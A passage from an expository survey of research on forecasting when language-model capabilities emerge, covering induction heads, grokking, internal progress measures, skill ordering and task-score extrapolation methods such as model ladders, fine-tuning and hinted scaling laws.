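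Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked 34 transformers during training. They measured how much more context improved the models' predictions by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. At first, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to about 0.4, and it stayed there afterward, whatever the model's size. This means the later token's perplexity went from at most 14% lower to about 33% lower. Induction heads formed in the same window. Strict scoring can't have created the jump, because the measure is a difference in loss.

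The transition also left a visible bump in the average loss, which fell faster for a while before levelling off again. Most new skills affect too little of the text to change the average noticeably, but repeated text is common enough that predicting it better visibly lowers the loss. The new heads made some predictions worse, though. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rose because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

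There is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. Networks with one layer, which can't normally form induction heads, showed no jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form them, the jump appeared in one-layer networks and came earlier in deeper ones. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and some of it comes from runs with just 15 checkpoints.

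*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the same transition in a task where the loss is not averaged with the loss on other text. The network had to choose one of five labels, two of which appeared in the prompt. It first learned to guess between those two, which gives a loss of about 0.69, compared with 1.61 for guessing among all five. Then the loss suddenly dropped almost to zero as the induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

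### Forecasting when induction heads form

A sudden change can still be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form depends on only two settings:

$$N_{\text{tokens}} \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of text sequences in each training update and $C$ is the length of a sequence in tokens. Doubling $B$ delays the transition by about 55% in tokens, and doubling $C$ delays it by about 30%. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

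This is encouraging for forecasting, since a developer knows both settings before training starts. But it also means induction heads are not emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense. Small models acquire them at about the same point as large ones, so induction heads can't explain how large models gain abilities that small ones lack.

The equation gives the same date for every run with the same settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between such runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, which differed only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. They learned to copy from earlier text after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. Howe then checked how well three signals would have predicted the onset in each run:

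| Signal | Rank correlation with the onset | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| The previous-token head (the first head of the pair) reaches a set strength | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below the best threshold, chosen with hindsight | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Slight early improvement in copying | −0.03 | No useful timing |

The loss ranked the runs as accurately as the previous-token head did, but only because it reflected the change once the change was practically under way. Howe learned nothing about timing from the slight early gains in copying, even though they are a graded score on the task itself, the kind of signal worth watching according to the compounding model.

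Howe tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new runs. Copying began within the predicted interval in all ten runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. In networks that could not learn to copy, the rule raised no alarms until Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful for another reason. On that language, the previous-token head formed in all ten networks that could not copy, causing ten false alarms. A precursor can therefore be necessary for an ability without the ability following. Requiring both the head and early signs of copying removed the false alarms.

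The same order of events appears in models that other people trained. In the open model family OLMo-2, the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had a previous-token head but no copying ability. The next measured checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, had both. With checkpoints that far apart, outsiders can confirm which came first but can't test a precise forecast.

### Grokking

With induction heads, the training loss at least showed some sign of the transition. In *grokking*, a network memorizes its training examples and performs badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly generalizes. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail what happens in one such case.

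The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did poorly on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The loss on unseen pairs also fell suddenly, so again the jump doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

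Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network treats numbers as rotations around a circle. For the sum of $a$ and $b$, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score built from waves of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which reach their maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum. A single wave is not enough. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. The network uses five values of $k$, and with $k = 35$ the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so only the right answer does well on all the waves. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these five frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70%, which is strong evidence that they had found the actual method.

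This allowed them to define two measures of progress. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them. Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
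|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built the general method gradually over 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network then improved suddenly when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters, removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with that method.

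The early signs are clear in retrospect, but nobody could have used them as an alarm. Calculating either measure requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Even with the measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen, because they did not know the critical value of restricted loss.

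### Measures that don't require a known mechanism

A more general measure would be much more useful. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. On SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into sequences of actions, this measure spiked before accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. The spike came with 53% of the time to grokking remaining at the fastest learning rate and 97% at the slowest. Only one run never grokked, so the experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate. The fitted formula for the warning time also can't hold for slow training, because it gives a warning longer than the run itself for any run that takes more than about 39,000 steps to grok.

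Howe's results are a reason for caution about such measures. A similar measure, computed from the network's spectrum without knowledge of the task, initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in grokking experiments. In new runs it raised false alarms on networks that never generalized, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting changes he made to the training procedure. The overall size of the network's weights predicted grokking well in ordinary runs, but it gave no warning when Howe held that size fixed.

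*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure related to the flatness of the loss landscape to divide a small language model's training into stages. These stages coincide with changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour. The measure helps researchers find transitions they weren't looking for, but it doesn't give them advance warning.

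### Hidden progress on parity

The networks in Nanda and colleagues' experiment had to unlearn what they had memorized. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found a similar plateau in networks that had nothing to memorize because they received fresh examples at every step. The task was of the same odd-or-even kind as Michaud and colleagues' subtasks, and the network had to learn which positions in the string of bits mattered. With three relevant positions out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets. A rule that uses only two of the correct positions is no more accurate than guessing, so finding some of the positions barely helps.

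The error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights made steady progress during this plateau. Each update pushes the weights for relevant positions slightly differently from the other weights, and these small pushes add up. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew during the plateau, in a pattern that differed from the one seen with random labels. If training were a random search that eventually got lucky, some runs should have succeeded very early, but none did in a million trials.

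They also proved, for a simplified network, that almost all of the training time can pass without visible progress. Suppose there are $k \geq 3$ relevant positions, one in each block of $n'$ bits, and let $T(\epsilon)$ be the time at which the error first falls to $\epsilon$. Then

$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)} \geq 1 - O\!\left((n')^{1-k/2}\right).$$

With three relevant positions, the share of training time that remains after the error reaches 49% shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n'}$ as the block length $n'$ grows. Making the blocks four times as long therefore at least halves the upper limit on this share. In such a case, a graded score on the answers helps little, because the answers show almost none of the progress.

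In two of the network designs that Barak and colleagues tested, however, the error declined steadily from the start, with no plateau. An ability that appears suddenly in one design may therefore appear gradually in another.

### Grammar in a masked language model

Parity and modular addition are artificial tasks, but *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports two linked transitions in BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary English text from books and Wikipedia. The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Later in the drop, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous metrics.

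Chen and colleagues then changed the training objective to discourage attention between grammatically related words. Without this attention pattern, the model never showed the later sudden improvement in grammar, which is much better evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone. But across random seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with the model's ability. Encouraging it throughout training led to early gains but a worse final model, while suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps improved later results.

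The warning would also have been short. The internal change was itself sudden, and grammar improved less than about 10,000 steps later, in a run planned for a million. A precursor that develops gradually, like the circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network, leaves more time to notice it.

### Breakthroughs in parts of the loss

Studies of known skills can find only the transitions that someone thought to look for. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) search for unknown ones by splitting up the loss in two ways. They track each example separately, and they divide each change in its loss among different directions in which the parameters move. For an example $x$ and parameters $\theta_t$ at step $t$,

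$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

where each $b$ is one direction and $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss. Their method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. It then groups examples whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction, since these may depend on the same new skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate carrying. In the best group, only 51% of the examples involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the examples in one group did. In a network with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that correspond to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after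 the first clause of a sentence.

These results support the idea that smooth learning can consist of many separate steps, but they are weaker evidence of sudden gains in ability. In the Wikipedia model, the groups' loss curves were smooth, and the breakthroughs appeared only after Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by direction. Someone testing the model on exactly the examples in a group would therefore have seen gradual improvement. Their count of hidden breakthroughs, 36% of the POLCA groups in the addition task, is also generous. They counted a group if the sharpest bend in its curve came after the average loss had flattened, but every curve has a sharpest bend, so even a gentle one could count.

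The method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, which makes it hard to apply to large models. It also requires a completed run, so its main use for early warning might be to suggest which groups of examples to track separately in later runs.

### The order in which skills appear

If skills appear in a consistent order, a developer could watch for the ones that normally come first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests the "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis", that skills do appear in a consistent order, on models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It uses 91 tasks, 53 of them simple, such as making a noun plural or translating a word. The other 38 are mostly combinations, such as making a noun plural and then writing it in capitals. A skill counts as emerged when exact-match accuracy first exceeds 80%.

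Skills appeared in a similar order across models, even when their training data differed. The average rank correlation over 45 pairs of models was 0.81 (range 0.64 to 0.93). Copying came first, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, word forms, translation and finally harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined skill appeared no earlier than its components. In three of the exceptions, the combined skill appeared before both components, so they could not have served as a warning.

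The consistency depends on the definition of emergence. When a skill instead counts as emerged once a model reaches half of its own best score, the average correlation drops to 0.53 and is close to zero for some pairs of models. A fixed threshold is more relevant to safety, since people care whether a model can do something, not how close it is to its own best score. But the shared order may partly reflect how hard each task is under exact match, where longer answers leave more room for error. The study was not designed to establish whether the skills appeared suddenly.

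It also predicts how accuracy on a combined task changes during training without using that task's own scores. It compares tasks by their *function vectors*, which are averages of the network's internal activity just before it answers correctly. Tasks with similar vectors tend to improve at similar times, so the paper estimates accuracy on each of 26 held-out tasks at a given step from the accuracy on similar tasks at the same step. The average $R^2$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

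The method estimates a missing score at one point in training from other scores at that same point, so it doesn't forecast later scores. It also needs prompts that the model answers correctly, which don't exist for a skill the model lacks. The $R^2$ here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape but half the right height would get a perfect score. For the 13-billion-parameter model, using only simple tasks as a basis raised $R^2$ from 0.84 to 0.86 but increased the average error from 10 to 24 percentage points.

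The stable order may be more useful than the predicted curves. If a new model could translate but couldn't yet do multi-step arithmetic, its developer would have some reason to expect arithmetic next. The study is little help in predicting when, because the timing varied between models much more than the order did.

### From small networks to frontier models

Induction heads are the strongest evidence that these findings apply to large models, since the same transition occurs in networks with 50 million and 7 billion parameters. But it happens in the first 1 or 2% of a large model's training. A developer worried about cyberattacks or weapons wants to know about abilities that appear much later, or only in models larger than any before. Such abilities probably depend on many circuits. If those circuits form at different times, an ability could grow gradually even though each circuit forms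 abruptly, as in the quantization model.

Finding a precursor is harder still. The previous-token head was a useful warning sign because researchers already understood how induction heads work. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model writes a working exploit. Researchers could study a model that has an ability and then look for the same mechanism while training another, but this doesn't help with abilities that no model has yet. For those, testing component skills is more practical, if the components are known and false alarms like those in Howe's trap language are tolerable.

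The warning might also be brief. Across 80 of Howe's runs, the precursor appeared at a median of 84% of the time copying took to emerge. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion for other abilities, but if it held for a dangerous ability that emerged on day 60 of a training run, the precursor would appear around day 51. Nine days is enough to pause the run and test the model, but not to prepare defences outside the laboratory.

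Grokking is probably the least representative case. It depends on training repeatedly on a small set of examples, and Nanda and colleagues found that the delay between memorizing and generalizing disappeared when they provided enough data, although training and test loss still fell sharply. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that generalization also comes well after memorization in a language model's pretraining. It tracks the shift through which "experts", or specialized parts of the network, process each token, without needing a separate test set. This suggests that ordinary training loss can fail to show later changes in large models too, though the method applies only to networks built from such experts.

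None of these experiments tracks a model through reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of a frontier model's skill. An internal monitor calibrated during pretraining could miss an ability that appears later. It could also miss one that the pretrained network already had but did not use until post-training made its use more likely.

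## Forecasts of task performance made from smaller models

Even a steep jump in task performance is not a surprise if someone predicted it. Forecasts therefore test predictability more directly than re-scored charts or studies of circuits do. Researchers usually train small models, fit curves to their results, and compare the extrapolated score with a larger model's actual score.

A successful forecast is stronger evidence that early warning is possible if the small models could not yet do the task at all, because extending a rising curve is much easier than predicting when a flat one will start to rise. It is also stronger evidence if the forecaster made the prediction before the large model's score existed. Most studies use existing models and leave the largest ones out of the fit. This keeps the largest models' scores out of the calculation, but researchers can still settle on a method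 because it happens to work on those models.

### The two-step method

Most forecasters don't go straight from compute to task score. They first predict a loss and then convert it into a score. The first step commonly uses a version of the scaling law that treats the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ separately:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

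The second step is often an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L-L_0)}}.$$

Here $b$ is roughly the score from guessing, $a+b$ is the highest possible score, and $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them. The number $k$ sets the steepness and is negative, since accuracy falls as loss rises. The loss $L$ can be the pretraining loss, which makes the formula a loss-to-task curve, or the loss on the task's correct answers.

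Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose small training runs give the curve

$$L = 0.50 + 0.30\,N^{-0.3} + 0.20\,D^{-0.3},$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters and $D$ in hundreds of billions of tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens has a loss of 1.00. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, the curve predicts 0.50 + 0.167 + 0.066, or about 0.73. Suppose the small models' scores on a four-option test fit a sigmoid with $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.25$, $k = -10$ and $L_0 = 0.75$. The small model should then score 31% and the large one 66%.

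Small errors in the first step can grow in the second. If the large model's predicted loss were 5% too high, the forecast would drop from 66% to 59%. The same relative error would change the small model's score by only about two points, because that model is still on the flat part of the curve. If all the small models are on the flat part, however, their scores contain almost no information about $k$ and $L_0$, and very different curves fit them equally well.

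### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also forecast results on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the HumanEval forecast before training finished, using only information available before the run began.

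For the coding forecast, OpenAI assumed that

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(\text{pass rate})\big] = \alpha\,C^{-k},$$

where the average is over a set of problems, $C$ is training compute, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive. For a single problem, this is the compounding formula again, with a success rate that rises as the exponential of a shrinking power law. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

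OpenAI made a real forecast over a large compute gap, but the small models already had some of the ability it predicted. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once when given many attempts. It also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, while the usual test score is the average pass rate itself. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a rate of 9.5%. Grouping problems of similar difficulty makes this difference smaller.

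OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as one example of a task on which performance was still hard to predict. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the outcome. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $500, and wins. The bet was still a bad one, because it loses $41 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the solved examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can learn to judge bets by their outcome. Earlier models got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

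Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta predicted the loss on correct answers from compute, and then accuracy from that loss. Meta made this forecast for only one benchmark, the science questions of ARC Challenge, so it couldn't show how often the method fails.

### Model ladders

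Bhagia and colleagues tried the method on eight multiple-choice tests. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same data mixture as two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The two OLMo 2 models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the most compute-intensive small model. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two large models combined.

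The average error was 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the other. The errors varied widely by test. Here they are as a percentage of the actual score:

| Test | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
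| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC Easy | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC Challenge | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On ARC Challenge, both models did better than predicted. A forecast divergence of this size can come from the choice of loss, though a developer might have taken it for an unexpected gain in scientific reasoning. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on correct answers with the loss on general web text, the prediction error for the smaller model fell from 16.9% to 1.4%. The same change raised the larger model's prediction error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%, and no single choice of loss was best on every test.

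Some of the errors were foreseeable. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss of one ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tests, including two left out of the main study for being noisy, the fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in predicting accuracy from loss. A forecaster can measure this fluctuation before training the large model and put less trust in forecasts for noisy tests.

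The ladder study avoided the hardest case, though, which is the more common format where the model sees all the answer options and replies with a letter. Models can do this only at several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues instead scored each option by its loss when written out in full, because this measures progress in small models too. They say that accuracy in the lettered format is harder to extrapolate from their ladder.

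### Fine-tuning to predict when an ability will appear

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed this harder case using only models that scored about as well as guessing. A graded score would not have been enough for all their tasks, since performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA stayed flat and then rose even on a score based on probabilities. They instead used fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than a model that is only prompted, so the ability appears in weaker models. When the researchers used more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

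Their method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model at different pretraining losses and fine-tune each on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data, describe the scores by a line that is flat and then rises, $A\max(E - L, 0) + B$. The bend $E$ is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears.
3. Fit a curve to the way the bend moves with the number of examples $D$: $E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$.
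4. Follow the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

In practice, they fit steps two and three together. As a made-up example, suppose the bend is at a loss of 2.18 with 5,000 examples and 2.06 with 500. If $\alpha = 1$, the curve puts the bend at 1.82 for a prompt with five examples. The scaling law for loss then converts 1.82 into an amount of compute.

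Snell and colleagues fitted their curves to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The predicted bend was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Task | Compute at onset, relative to the strongest model used |
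|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are among the clearest cases of someone predicting a rise from models on the flat part of the curve. However, the leads are short, and the tolerance of 0.1 in loss is generous. For another model family, LLaMA 2, Snell and colleagues equate a 0.15 fall in loss with an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 is equivalent to a nearly threefold difference in model size, which is about as large as the leads. Many of their forecasts were much closer than 0.1. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, so the record is less consistent than the table suggests.

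Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, even the largest LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16% on its first attempt. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept the same training data.

The method needs training examples, which researchers would have to write for a dangerous skill. It may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the onset. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced anyway, or bring out an ability the model already had. In the second case, a developer would have reason to worry before the predicted date, because anyone who could fine-tune the weaker model could already use the ability.

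### Grouping questions by difficulty

Wu and Lo based a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, on their finding that easy and hard questions show opposite trends. They sort questions into three groups by how well the smaller models did on them. They fit one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, extend both, and average them. They then convert this average into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the smaller models' results.

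The forecasting method was tested on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian question answering, using only models below the point where accuracy took off. On MMLU, it predicted a rise that an ordinary sigmoid missed. On arithmetic, the sigmoid gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

The test favored the method because Wu and Lo picked the take-off point by eye, from charts that included the larger models. They also chose curves to suit the shapes they had already seen, using a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions. Such curves can turn sharply outside the range of the data. On MMLU, the forecast was too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones, so the average was accurate partly because the errors cancelled out. The method gives forecasters a reason to examine easy and hard questions separately when the average is flat, but this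 test doesn't show that it could have predicted when the average would rise.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve?

Each of these studies covers a few tasks, which the researchers chose. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues that had reported predictable scaling. They plotted each task's scores against the loss on held-out text and sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve:

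- *Predictable:* the score follows a straight line once a simple formula, such as an exponential, has transformed the loss.
- *Inverse:* the score gets worse as loss falls.
- *Nonmonotonic:* the score changes direction.
- *Noisy:* there is a trend, but the points scatter widely around it.
- *Trendless:* there is no visible relation.
- *Breakthrough:* the score stays flat and then rises, as in a sigmoid.

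Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The other 61% fell into five irregular categories, and only one of these, breakthroughs, covers tasks where performance jumped. Someone who applied the standard curve to every task would often have been wrong, and in several different ways.

The result also depended on which text was used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training data looked better.

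A comparison of two research groups' results covered ten tasks that both had used. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different prompts, network designs and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared with a wider range. A task that seems to have no trend may therefore follow an ordinary curve that is visible only over a wider range of losses.

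The 39% figure describes one set of models and tests, so it is not a general rate at which abilities are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better techniques might raise it. The sorting also relies on judgment, and other researchers might classify borderline tasks differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a curve for a new task just because similar curves worked for MMLU and HellaSwag. Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy is especially hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

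Forecasts can also go wrong because the small models were poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters. They varied how many training settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each size. No scaling law was visible with four settings per size. A recognizable but imprecise one appeared with 64, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning raises the small models' losses more. The fitted curve is then too steep, and the large model seems to fall short of expectations. The experiments did not forecast task scores, so they show only that careful tuning helps with the first step, forecasting loss.

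### Forecasts within a single training run

Two studies from 2026 use more information about each model than its average loss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of assuming a particular curve. They trained it on 9,504 records of how a model's accuracy on a task changed during training. NeuNeu predicts the accuracies in the rest of a new training run from those in the first 20% and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual pieces of text.

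Over 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard sigmoid, even though the researchers gave the sigmoid the model's true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on model families it had not seen in training, where the sigmoid's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones. NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were close to accurate, with 77.6% of the results falling in the range meant to contain 80%.

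The researchers trained one version of NeuNeu on past accuracies alone and another that also received the average probability the language model assigned to text, which is closely related to its average loss. The version without loss information was more accurate on eight of ten standard benchmarks. The full NeuNeu, which uses individual probabilities, did best on all but one of the ten, so those probabilities contain useful information that averaging removes. However, the forecasts seem to depend mostly on past accuracies, which are least informative when a score has been flat from the start.

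In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model follows an expert's solution. The model reads the solution instead of writing one, and the researchers record, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the expert's steps. The researchers compute 80 such measures and, for each task, pick the one that was easiest to extrapolate within the early part of training.

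They tested this on one run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, predicting its final accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests from the first eighteenth of training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The new measure was best on only five of the ten tests. On ARC Easy, the loss curve was almost exactly right, while the new measure missed by 4.9 points. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues showed that the measures follow smooth curves during pretraining, but did not forecast accuracy. As with other graded scores, a smooth curve can't be used to predict when correct answers will begin.

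### Giving small models part of the solution

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that task performance can be forecast even while small models' scores are flat. They make a test easier by revealing varying amounts of a worked solution. A small model that solves almost nothing by itself may solve some problems when given half the solution. Its accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has much the same effect as extra scale.

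They fit a single formula to all the small models at all levels of help:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(C,H) = \max\!\big(F,\; \ell + (A-\ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of compute, $H$ is the amount of help, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The score stays at a floor $F$ until the sigmoid rises above it, and $\ell$ and $A$ are the sigmoid's lower and upper limits. If $\beta_1 = 1.5$ and $\beta_2 = 3$, for instance, seeing half the solution has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, they enter its compute and set $H$ to zero.

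One test of this method used Delphi, an open series of models trained with increasing compute, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The models in the fit used at most $10^{20}$ FLOP and solved no more than about 2% of the problems without help. The forecast for a model with 1,000 times as much compute was within 3 percentage points of its actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the target's compute.

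For this forecast, van Adrichem and colleagues used a stronger kind of help than showing text. At each step, they added the scores that a more capable "teacher" model, which could see the full solution, gave to every possible next token. This requires a suitable teacher with the same tokenizer. Without one, they made one forecast by showing the beginning of the solution and another by showing the solution with random words hidden, then averaged the two. On Delphi, when they extrapolated beyond a tenfold increase in compute, one forecast was much too low and the other much too high, so the average benefited from their opposite errors.

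Hints also helped with post-trained models. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the largest model would score almost 100%, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across the model families and tests in their main results, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

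These results warrant caution. The researchers chose their formula after seeing how well it described whole model families, including the largest models. Chance differences between training runs also affected the forecasts. The average error of the Delphi forecasts was 3.3 points with three random seeds at most compute levels, but 10.2 points with only one. The main results also leave out tests on which every model in a family scored zero, because predicting zero would be trivial. Those tests could have helped show whether the method sometimes predicts a rise that doesn't come.

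The method also needs correct, readable solutions. Human experts could write these for many dangerous skills, but they don't exist for an ability that nobody has yet. Still, a 1,000-fold lead on a task that small models practically could not do is much larger than the fourfold lead that Snell and colleagues achieved.

Jones and colleagues (2025) study a related problem, which is forecasting how often a model will show rare behaviours after release, when it receives far more queries than it did in testing. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per query has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 test queries, but should appear about ten times in 10 million real ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that each attempt can be expensive. One attempt at a realistic hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs about $3,000 to $5,000 in computing with a frontier model.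 Van Adrichem's team suggests letting a model start partway through a successful attempt, but has not tested this on dangerous abilities.

### Forecasts across model generations

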